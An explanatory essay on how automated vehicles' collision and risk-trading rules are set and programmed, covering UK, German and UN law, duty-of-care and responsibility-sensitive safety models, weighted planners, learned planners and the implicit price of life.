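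Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. The government asked in 2025 for evidence on what the statement should contain, and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

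The British standard is useful for deciding how much space to leave or how fast to pass a school. It is much less useful in the tunnel case, because people don't agree on which person a careful and competent driver would hit. It also sets a level of safety without specifying who should benefit. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on average while moving some of the remaining risk from passengers to cyclists, unless the Statement of Safety Principles prevents this.

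The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which covers cars that steer themselves on motorways, includes guidance on what the automated car should do when another car cuts in. The guidance uses a model of a skilled human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The automated car should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. The model does not cover whom to protect in a collision that the driver could not have avoided.

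A UN forum has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which it aimed to adopt in June 2026. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to show evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They would have to justify their safety decisions, but that standard does not determine how a car should divide a risk between two people.

Italy's government approved a draft Highway Code on 13 October 2026. According to Giornale di Brescia's *Se il volante passa all’intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, the draft defines automated and fully automated vehicles for the first time and creates the role of *controllore*, or controller. The controller is expected to intervene in emergencies and remains responsible even while the car is driving itself. The British Act, by contrast, generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for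 how the car drives itself.

The newspaper rightly points out that deciding who is responsible for an accident does not settle who may choose the machine's principles beforehand. A controller can do little if a child falls into the road one second before impact, so the software will usually determine the outcome even where a human is responsible.

### The duty of care that drivers already owe

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, thinks existing traffic law contains most of the answer. He developed this proposal with colleagues at Ford and described it in an interview with Stanford HAI. Drivers owe a duty of care to everyone else on the road. They normally fulfil it by obeying traffic laws, and may depart from those laws only when necessary to avoid a collision.

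An automated car may therefore cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if the opposite lane is empty. It may not exceed the speed limit just because the surrounding traffic does.

Gerdes argues that if automated cars always fulfil this duty, collisions will happen only when someone else fails in theirs, or when something like a mechanical failure or a falling tree causes them. If another driver runs a red light, the automated car still owes that driver care and must do everything physically possible, short of involving anyone else, to avoid a crash. If a cyclist suddenly enters its lane, the car may not swerve into a law-abiding driver alongside, even if it calculates that the driver would be hurt less than the cyclist.

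The proposal has a practical advantage over harm minimisation because the car does not have to predict and compare injuries. It also needs less information than Kauppinen's liability rule, since the car only has to determine whether a possible manoeuvre would breach its duty to somebody else, not how reckless the cyclist was. Road users can also understand the arrangement. If they follow the rules, no car will deliberately steer into them to save another person.

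Its strictness is harder to defend. Suppose the car could save the cyclist's life by scraping the vehicle alongside, with a 1 per cent chance of slightly injuring its driver. Many people would want it to. Gerdes replies that such calculations are unreliable because too much about a collision is unknowable. This is convincing when the expected injuries are similar, but not when one person is likely to die and the other is likely to suffer only damage to their car.

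The proposal also gives no clear answer when nobody has broken a rule. If a tree falls in front of the car, there is no careless person with whom to resolve the conflict. In the tunnel case, the child may be too young to owe anyone a duty of care, and the passenger has done nothing wrong. The car has obligations to both. Gerdes finds it unpalatable for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a larger group, but his view doesn't establish how far the car may endanger its passengers to save a child.

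Existing law may also be less of a guide than he suggests, because courts have mostly judged drivers who acted under pressure rather than programmers who planned ahead. Designers who program a car to do what courts have excused in frightened drivers could still fall short of what people may reasonably expect of them.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

In the same interview, Gerdes compared his rules with responsibility-sensitive safety, a model that engineers at the Israeli company Mobileye proposed in 2017. The model turns a few principles of careful driving into formulas. Under these rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or force its right of way, and it must drive carefully where its view is limited.

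The formula for following another car gives the smallest safe distance:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The car behind takes a time t to respond, accelerates at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the braking distance of the car in front.

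Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. If the response time is half a second, a is 3 metres per second squared, b is 5 and B is 8, the safe distance is about 32 metres. The German ordinance requires manufacturers to assume that other vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. With that value for B, the distance rises to about 37 metres.

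There would be no collisions if every driver followed these rules and the assumptions were correct, but other people break the rules, and assumptions can be wrong. Engineers also have to assume a top speed for a child who might run out from behind a parked vehicle. After the Santa Monica collision, the American regulator was in effect asking whether Waymo's assumptions suited a street beside a school.

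Responsibility-sensitive safety also requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. When every remaining path leads to a collision, the car cannot do this, and the model does not rank the paths. The model is meant to ensure that the car is never at fault, but people can still be hurt when it is not.

### What the engineer still has to decide

The table applies the German rules and Gerdes's proposal to four cases.

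| Case | German rules | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| The child or the passenger at the tunnel | The car may not put the passenger first or spare the child because of age; otherwise open | The car brakes as hard as it can; whether it may steer into the wall is unclear |
| One passenger or four pedestrians | The car may not put the passenger first; saving the four is not clearly forbidden | The car brakes as hard as it can; whether it may steer into the wall is unclear |
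| A motorcyclist with a helmet or one without | Probably open, since a helmet is not a characteristic like age or sex | Open if neither rider broke a rule |
| Three reckless runners or one man on the footpath | The commission would not sacrifice the man; the bill has no express rule | The car brakes and hits the runners |

In the motorcycle case, the legal ban on using personal characteristics probably does not cover helmets, so engineers who want to avoid penalising careful riders must themselves exclude helmet use from the machine's decision.

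Even where the law is clear, it rarely gives the numbers that a car's planning software needs. German law puts human life above property, but doesn't specify how small a risk to a person must be before the car may ignore it when deciding whether to swerve around a parked van. It also doesn't specify how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, or how the car should divide small risks between a cyclist and an oncoming driver in normal traffic.

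The ordinance does limit the acceleration of a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers, normally to 2.4 metres per second squared, presumably so that they do not fall. If this limit also applies to braking, a shuttle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop, compared with about 4 metres in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. The vehicle may exceed the limit when the danger to passengers and other people requires it, so the engineer has to decide how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before the shuttle risks throwing its passengers to the floor.

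Engineers also influence who gets protected, even before the planner makes any comparison. As Hölzer explains, smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect, so children may be less safe even if the planner ignores age. Training data may also include too few people from some groups. To correct this, engineers have to label people in the data by characteristics such as age or skin tone, although the planner is not allowed to use those characteristics to decide whose life counts for more. Hölzer does not think engineers can remove all these differences and wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

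Under the ordinance, the German licensing authority may demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms. This could reveal whether a car treats a passenger's life as worth more than a pedestrian's, which would be illegal. But the law sets no numerical limit against which the authority could judge a car that accepts a one-in-a-million risk to a cyclist to save its passengers ten seconds.

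## How a collision rule becomes software

A car's trajectory planner can only compare numbers, so engineers have to turn any collision rule, such as a legal requirement to put human life first, into something the planner can calculate. They can rank the things the car must avoid, add up weighted penalties in a cost function, or train the software on human judgments. Real designs often combine these methods.

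### Ranked constraints

Before Gerdes proposed the duty-of-care approach, he and his Stanford colleague Sarah Thornton worked out a ranking. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. The controller chooses the steering, throttle and braking that give the lowest value of a cost function. For a car following a planned path, a simple cost function is

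J = C₁ Σ e² + C₂ Σ |Δδ|

Here e is the car's distance from the path at each moment, Δδ is the change in steering angle from one moment to the next, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. If an engineer raises C₂, the car steers more gently but drifts further from the path.

A cost function suits goals that a car may trade against each other, such as accuracy and comfort. It works less well for collisions. An engineer could give hitting a pedestrian a million times the weight of a sharp turn, but weights that far apart can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. Gerdes and Thornton prefer a constraint, a condition that every permitted path must satisfy. They compare cost functions to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and constraints to duty-based ethics, which rules some actions out.

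They propose three constraints, in the style of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding the object would break the first or second rule.

Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human being. Gerdes and Thornton replaced "harm" with "collision" because a car can classify what is in front of it much more easily than it can predict an injury. But a laser scanner gives the car much less information than a human driver's eyes and brain provide, and the software may misclassify what it detects.

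In a dilemma, no path satisfies every constraint. Engineers normally deal with this by "softening" the constraints. For each rule they add a slack variable s, which measures how far a path breaks the rule, and the planner minimises

J + W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + W₃s₃

The weights W are very large, so whenever a path can satisfy every rule, the planner chooses one with all three slack variables at zero. When no such path exists, it chooses the path with the smallest weighted violation. Engineers preserve the ranking of the rules by making W₁ much larger than W₂, and W₂ much larger than W₃.

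The ranking is then no longer absolute. If W₁ is 1,000 times W₂, the planner will allow a small breach of the pedestrian rule to prevent a breach of the vehicle rule more than 1,000 times as large. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that the car follows duties until it reaches a dilemma and then weighs possible breaches against each other.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) mention a stricter design that reduces the risk to each class of road user in order of priority. It first finds the paths with the lowest risk to the highest-priority class, and uses the other classes only to choose among those paths. This preserves the ranking but gives tiny differences too much influence. Suppose one path poses a risk of 0.00100 to a pedestrian and 0.50 to another driver, and a second path poses risks of 0.00101 and 0.01. The planner would choose the first path, although no sensor could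 reliably detect the difference in the pedestrian's risk. To prevent this, engineers would have to decide how close two risks must be to count as equal.

Goodall's objection to the scheme was that a car might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding another vehicle. Suppose the car will certainly hit the vehicle at 10 kilometres an hour if it brakes, and has a 99 per cent chance of hitting it at 70 if it accelerates. If every collision with a vehicle carries the same penalty, the car accelerates, because the expected number of collisions is 0.99 for accelerating and 1 for braking. If the penalty instead grows with the square of the speed, as the energy of the impact does, the expected penalty is 10² = 100 for braking and 0.99 × 70² = 4,851 for accelerating, so the car brakes. But this requires engineers to estimate how bad each collision would be, which is the calculation Gerdes and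 Thornton wanted to avoid.

The three rules also depend on what the car hits rather than on who gets hurt. In the tunnel case, the child is a pedestrian and the wall is an object, so the car must steer into the wall, however dangerous that is for the passenger. Gerdes's later duty-of-care proposal doesn't settle this case. If the car must hit either one pedestrian or three, the three rules don't determine which, because all four people belong to the top class.

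Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge that their rules will sometimes give worse results than a full calculation of harm. For example, a car might cause very expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might accept this in return for a clear rule, since unavoidable collisions should be very rare. This is a reasonable argument for the order of the three classes, but it does not help with choices within a class.

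Gerdes and Thornton would treat traffic law differently, as a cost. In their simulations, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road. If the lane markings are a hard constraint, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. If crossing them only carries a cost, the car can pass on the left where overtaking is allowed and nothing is coming, or use the hard shoulder where it is safe. Human drivers already treat many traffic laws this way, though Gerdes and Thornton admit that a machine programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling".

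The ranking also has to include commands from the people in the car. Every autonomous vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency button that returned control to the driver. A driver who presses it a second before a crash overrides all three rules, perhaps without having watched the road. Asimov's robots, by contrast, must disobey an order that would harm somebody. Gerdes and Thornton leave open whether a car should hand over control when it predicts a collision.

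### A planner that weighs four principles

The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues estimates injuries as well as collisions. It describes each candidate path by distance along the road and offset to the side. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner uses these predictions and the road users' shapes to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment.

It then estimates the harm. The first step is the sudden change in speed that a collision would cause for road user A:

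Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. A logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S, converts the change in speed into a harm value:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area from American crash records, fitting one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

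Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms and are travelling at 5 metres per second. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. With the same invented coefficients for both people (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.5 and c_area = 0), the harm is 0.43 for the cyclist and 0.009 for the car's passenger. A planner that counted only harm to its own passenger would therefore give very little weight to avoiding the cyclist.

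H is the probability of at least a serious injury on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so their model does not distinguish between them. But treating the two alike is also a moral judgment, one many people would reject. The model ignores property damage and, as German law requires, age and sex.

The planner calculates the risk at each moment and takes the highest value as the risk of the whole path. It does not add the risks together, because the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent.

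The planner sorts paths into four validity levels. To reach the top level, a path's risk must stay within a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed this limit, the car stays behind them, even if its passenger is in a hurry.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not give a figure for the limit. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand much more from machines. Their group's follow-up study, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making* (2023), found in 2,000 simulated scenarios that a lower limit can reduce risk. However, a limit on each path does not limit the total risk over a year, because a car can take many paths whose risk is just below the limit.

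Four principles then determine the risk part of the score:

- **Mean risk** is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. It represents the harm-minimisation rule.
- **Inequality** is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- **The worst-off term** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
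- **Responsibility** reduces the weight of a person's risk in the mean if that person helped to create the danger.

The score is

w_B × (mean risk after the responsibility discount) + w_E × inequality + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ

where the three values of w are weights. The exponent γ matters as much as the weights. A possible harm of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the score if γ is 1, which is a hundred times a mean risk of 0.005. If γ is 8, it adds only 0.004. An engineer could therefore make the worst-off term either dominate the score or almost disappear without changing any of the three weights.

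The responsibility discount can have three sources. First, the planner calculates where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule, and a person who would be outside that area in a collision counts as partly responsible for it. Second, drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small share of responsibility, which grows with the vehicle's mass because heavier vehicles are more dangerous. The third source is a road user's freedom of action. For example, a driver who runs into the car ahead usually had more chance to prevent the crash than the driver in front.

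The discount never reaches 100 per cent, so the planner always gives some weight to a reckless person's safety. The discount resembles Kauppinen's view that people can become liable to bear a risk they created, but it applies only to the mean. The other two terms count a reckless person in full. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount for each violation to future research.

### Two paths past a cyclist

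In this invented example, a car with one passenger is about to pass a cyclist. It can take path A, close to the cyclist, or path B, farther from the cyclist but closer to oncoming traffic.

| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Mean risk | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.001 |

A selfish planner takes path A because it minimizes only the passenger's risk. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues takes path B, where the mean risk and the inequality in risk are both lower. The passenger's risk is four times as high on path B as on path A, but the cyclist's risk falls by more than the passenger's rises. The example leaves out the worst-off term, which would need a separate estimate of harm, and assumes nobody is at fault.

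Suppose the car has a third path, on which the passenger and the cyclist each face a risk of 0.005. The passenger is worse off than on path B, and the cyclist is no better off. But if the weights are equal, path B scores 0.0045 + 0.001 = 0.0055 and the third path scores 0.005, so the planner chooses it. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality, since a change can count as an improvement merely because it makes the luckier person worse off. Engineers could prevent this by rejecting any path that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody.

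### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave equal weight to each principle it used. The selfish planner minimised only its own car's risk, and the standard planner ignored risk.

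Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners exposed their own cars to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed other people to less. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most. They still faced more risk than anyone else, because collisions injure them more severely.

The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and the risk estimates to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the ethical planner chose paths to reduce its own estimates of risk, so a fall in those estimates is not surprising. Fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists would have been much better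 evidence.

The simulations also left out responsibility. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers could not test whether the discount would discourage people from stepping out in front of it. The planner allowed for uncertainty about where others would go, but not for errors in detecting them or in controlling the car.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, by the legal and ethical scholars Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), criticises the design. As Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise it, the planner takes some of its principles out of context, and in certain scenarios the principles may directly oppose each other. The third path past the cyclist creates such a conflict, since the mean favours path B and equality does not. People who hold several principles face conflicts too, so a conflict is not in itself a mistake. But the planner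 settles every conflict with a weighted sum, and weighting the principles equally does not provide a moral argument for any particular answer.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own criticism that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view, although two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. One may suffer more in a collision, or know less about what the other will do. The complaint about severity seems overstated, because the harm formula gives the cyclist and the passenger different values. The complaint about knowledge is stronger. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner may have the car's exact path, but the other driver does not know it.

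The alternative design by Tolksdorf and colleagues, published in February 2026, therefore estimates how well other people can predict the car's movements. Of its 683 test scenarios, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 were in merging traffic and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. The planner's egoistic mode minimised the car's own risk, its altruistic mode minimised everyone else's, and its collective mode minimised the average of the two. The researchers ran the altruistic and collective modes with low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the car would do.

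As described earlier, the car faced 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk in the collective mode than in the egoistic mode, while each of the other road users faced 8.4 to 22.3 per cent less. The altruistic mode did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently protecting other people much better than the collective mode did. This is some evidence against a rule that always puts strangers first, though the result may depend on how this planner calculates risk.

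The mode also affected how the car drove. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars waited. In one merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not. Considering others slowed the collective car only slightly. On average, it travelled about 1 per cent less distance at the T-junctions than the egoistic car did.

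The percentages are changes in a score based on the probability and energy of a collision, so a fall of 22 per cent does not mean 22 per cent fewer injuries. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They used the same level for everyone in a scenario, although a driver with the car in a blind spot knows less than one who can see it. A planner on the road would have to estimate each person's uncertainty separately.

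### Learning from human judgments

Engineers can also let software learn a rule from examples, though designers may still set how much each outcome counts. Li and Okhrin trained a planner by trial and error in a simulator that replayed real traffic recorded by Waymo. The planner earned 25 points for reaching its destination, lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road.

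Li and Okhrin also set a limit on risk, which they measured with the mean, inequality and worst-off terms from the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues. During training, the software tried to maximise

reward − λ × (expected risk − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the expected risk is above the limit, so the penalty for unsafe driving grows until the software changes its behaviour. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin trained the software on them more often. In their tests, it reduced risk compared with other learned planners and still drove well. The designers still chose the points, the limit and the principles.

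Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, went further and trained software on people's moral judgments. Their program takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and it then keeps the car on course or steers it left or right. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. The program receives each scenario as 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction.

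For each scenario, a written codebook specified which action would hurt the fewest pedestrians. That was swerving left in 100 scenarios, keeping going in 60 and swerving right in 40. A second version of the program had to learn a rule that Mbrice and colleagues call Kantian, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, under which the right answer was always to keep going. It learned this reliably, but a program that ignored every scenario could do the same, so Mbrice and colleagues treat the result only as a check that the training worked.

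The human judgments came from two people at a college, neither of whom had formally studied these moral theories. They looked at pairs of possible outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each outcome a score, so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The model predicts that a rater will prefer A half the time if the scores are equal, and about 73 per cent of the time if A scores one point more. The driving program then learned to choose actions with high scores. These scores made up 70 per cent of its reward, and basic safety rules made up the rest.

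The trained program chose the harm-minimising answer in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). It never swerved left, although this was the most common correct answer. Always swerving left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human judgments and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The gap is large, although the two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is a final test score and the second is the best score during training.

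Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction more than saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned this preference. They link the preference to omission bias, the well-documented tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Omission bias could explain why the program kept going too often, but not why it sometimes swerved right but never left. The researchers' training curves suggest a simpler explanation. At some point the score from the reward model stopped improving while the program's real performance continued to fall. The researchers describe this as overfitting to "human preference noise", which would mean the program had not faithfully learned anyone's ethics.

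Two raters would reveal little even if the training had worked perfectly. If one of them had an unusual view about passengers, that view would shape half of the program's moral training, and nobody could tell from the results whether the other rater, or most people, shared it. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings describe only these two people. They also kept no figures on how consistently their coders applied the codebook. The harm-minimising answer counted only pedestrians, so a rater who also cared about the passengers could have good reasons to disagree with it.

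Adding raters would fix the problem of unusual individuals, but not every problem. A rater who compares two outcomes cannot ask for everyone to count equally, and Bigman and Gray found that offering this option changes people's answers about cars. A reward model trained on millions of such comparisons might reproduce a bias very precisely. The study does show that engineers who want a car to minimise harm should program that goal directly rather than hope that human feedback will produce it.

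### Who sets the weights, and who can inspect them

Geisslinger and colleagues think all road users should agree on the weights, and that the right balance may differ between countries. They do not recommend a set themselves. For his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) ran a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment and derived weights from the participants' preferences. Unlike the Moral Machine, this survey can supply numbers for the planner, but a popular set of weights can still be unfair to the minority.

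A small change in the weights can change who bears a risk. Suppose the planner must choose between path B and a path on which the passenger's risk is 0.0005 and the cyclist's is 0.0075. The second path has a slightly lower mean risk than path B (0.0040 against 0.0045) but much greater inequality (0.007 against 0.001). Leaving out the worst-off term again, the planner will choose the second path, and expose the cyclist to the higher risk, only if the weight on equality is less than one-twelfth of the weight on the mean. A company could defend a ratio of one to ten or one to fifteen equally well, but the planner would expose the cyclist to the higher risk only at one to fifteen.

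Gerdes and Thornton see an advantage in writing a rule as costs and constraints, because programmers, regulators and road users can then discuss the priorities openly. The code for the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, is public on GitHub, and anyone who runs it can select "ethical", "ego" or "standard" weights with one word in a command. But a company could publish excellent code and still sell cars with the selfish "ego" setting. A regulator would need to check the settings in the cars on the road, and again after every software update.

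For that check, an inspector would need the exponent γ, the limit on risk, the discounts for responsibility and the coefficients of the harm formula, as well as the weights. If the formula underestimated injuries to cyclists by half, the planner would give cyclists too little protection even if the weights were fair. Geisslinger's thesis discusses requiring companies to report and disclose such information.

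Software is harder to inspect when it has learned its rule. The driving program by Mbrice and colleagues is tiny by current standards, but its decisions depend on roughly 44,000 learned numbers, none of which represents a pedestrian or a passenger. An inspector could read all of them without discovering that the program never swerves left. The researchers discovered this by counting its actions in the 200 scenarios, and regulators could test any planner the same way, even without seeing the company's code.

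Hölzer warns that a car which causes fewer crashes overall may still have moved danger from its passengers to pedestrians and cyclists. An inspector running such a test would therefore need to record the risk to each group separately and compare it with the risk under a planner that uses different weights in the same scenarios. The results would cover only the situations tested, which is a more serious limit for a learned planner.

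## Whether every decision rule contains a hidden price

A planner's weights determine how much one person's safety counts against another's. They also determine how much safety counts against time, comfort and money, and this is where critics see a price on human life. Their argument has three steps:

1. A moving machine gives up some safety in return for other goods, such as a shorter journey.
2. If it does this consistently, there is a fixed ratio between the safety it gives up and what it gains.
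3. That ratio is a price for human life, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

The first step is hard to deny. Goodall, quoted by the cycling website road.cc, says that everyone who gets on the road trades mobility against safety. The other two steps are less obvious.

### From weights to an exchange rate

An exchange rate is the amount of one outcome that an agent will give up for another. In an example from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent that is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit has an exchange rate of two. A planner's exchange rate follows from its cost function. Suppose it scores each path by

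J = w_R × R + w_T × T

where R is the expected number of deaths, T is the delay in hours, and the two values of w are weights. A second path is safer by ΔR but slower by ΔT. The planner is indifferent between the paths when the extra delay costs exactly as much as the extra safety is worth:

w_T × ΔT = w_R × ΔR, so ΔT ÷ ΔR = w_R ÷ w_T

The planner therefore treats one expected death as equal to w_R ÷ w_T hours of delay. If w_R is 500,000 and w_T is 1, it will accept a delay of up to half an hour to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a death. Doubling both weights would not change its choices, because only the ratio matters.

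The ratio is constant here because the formula is a weighted sum. If the penalty for delay grew with the square of the delay, the second minute would add three times as much penalty as the first, and a car that was already late would take more risk to save a minute. The word "fixed" in the second step is therefore too strong, but such a planner still trades risk against delay at a definite rate in each situation.

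### The numbers in Google's patent

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a Google patent granted in July 2014, uses the example of a car stuck behind a truck. Teller and Lombrozo give each bad event a magnitude and multiply it by the probability that changing lanes will cause the event.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
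|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

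Changing lanes would raise the car's chance of reading the traffic lights correctly from 60 to 90 per cent. Full knowledge of the lights is worth 100 points, so the move gains 30. If the car has no right turn planned, the penalties add up to 8 and the score is 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If it does plan to turn right, the penalties add up to 58, the score falls to −28, and the car stays behind the truck.

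These magnitudes make hitting one pedestrian as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns (100,000 ÷ 50). The patent gives no length for the delay, so suppose that each spoiled turn delays one person by five minutes. The 2,000 turns then add up to about 167 hours of delay.

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes dollar values for both time and safety. Its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, values an hour of one person's travel time at $21.80, which makes 167 hours worth about $3,630. It puts the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million, about 3,800 times as much. Both values are for 2024. For 2025, USDOT puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million.

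Teller and Lombrozo describe the details of their example as illustrative, and road.cc reports that Google used the numbers only to demonstrate how the algorithm works, so it would be wrong to conclude that Google priced a pedestrian at $3,630. That figure is also per collision, and not every collision is fatal. If one in ten of the pedestrians died and the other nine were unhurt, the implied figure would be about $36,300 per death. It would reach the official value only if about one collision in 3,800 was fatal.

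The calculation can also start from the official values. If every collision killed the pedestrian and a spoiled turn still counted for 50 points, hitting a pedestrian would need a magnitude of about 377 million. The penalty in the table would rise from 1 to about 3,770, and the car would never change lanes just to see a traffic light. That seems right, because a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing somebody is far too great a risk to take for a better view. In practice, a lane change is presumably much safer. But the example shows that reasonable-looking numbers can lead to a very bad trade, and an engineer would probably not notice without working out the exchange rate.

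USDOT makes this kind of trade openly. Its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* includes the values of life and travel time it uses to assess new regulations, and its *Guidance on Value of Time* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel. In one example from its presentation for grant applicants, a $50 million project separates a road from a railway at a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. USDOT values the prevented deaths at $9.59 million a year and the saved time at about $403,000, and adds the two.

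At the official values of $13.7 million per statistical death and $21.80 per hour of travel time, one statistical death is equivalent to about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of travel time. At that rate, a car could take a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody only if it saved at least 38 minutes of one person's time. To save ten seconds, it could take a risk of no more than about one in 226 million.

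### Absolute priority and the freezing robot

A designer might try to avoid an exchange rate between time and life by giving life absolute priority, so that the planner compares travel times only when two paths are equally safe. No number of hours saved would then offset a death.

However, a machine that follows this rule has almost no reason to move. Suppose a car in a garage can either drive somebody to the cinema, with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone on the way, or stay where it is, at no risk of killing anyone. Absolute priority keeps it in the garage, and will keep it there the next day for the same reason. This is the freezing robot problem again, and better sensors would solve it only if they reduced the risk of driving to exactly zero.

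One reply is that staying at home has risks too. If the passenger would otherwise drive an old car to the cinema, the driverless car might reduce the total risk by making the trip. An ambulance could also leave its garage, because a patient may die without it. This reply justifies journeys that make people safer, but not a trip taken purely for pleasure that the passenger would otherwise skip.

Another reply is to limit the priority to emergencies, roughly as German law does. A car can follow such a rule and still move, because most driving is not an emergency. But the car's speed and distance from the kerb before an emergency already reflect a trade between safety and time. Its designers also have to decide how likely a collision must be before the priority applies.

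### Limits on risk

A risk threshold also seems to avoid putting a price on life. Suppose a planner rejects every path above a maximum risk and takes the fastest of the rest. It applies no ratio between time and life, because it ignores differences in risk below the limit and rejects any path above it, however much time that path would save.

Somebody still has to choose the limit. Suppose a company is considering three limits, and every trip carries one person and uses the whole risk allowance (the numbers are invented).

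| Limit, in deaths per billion trips | Delay per trip compared with the loosest limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 2 | 1 second |
| 1 | 11 seconds |

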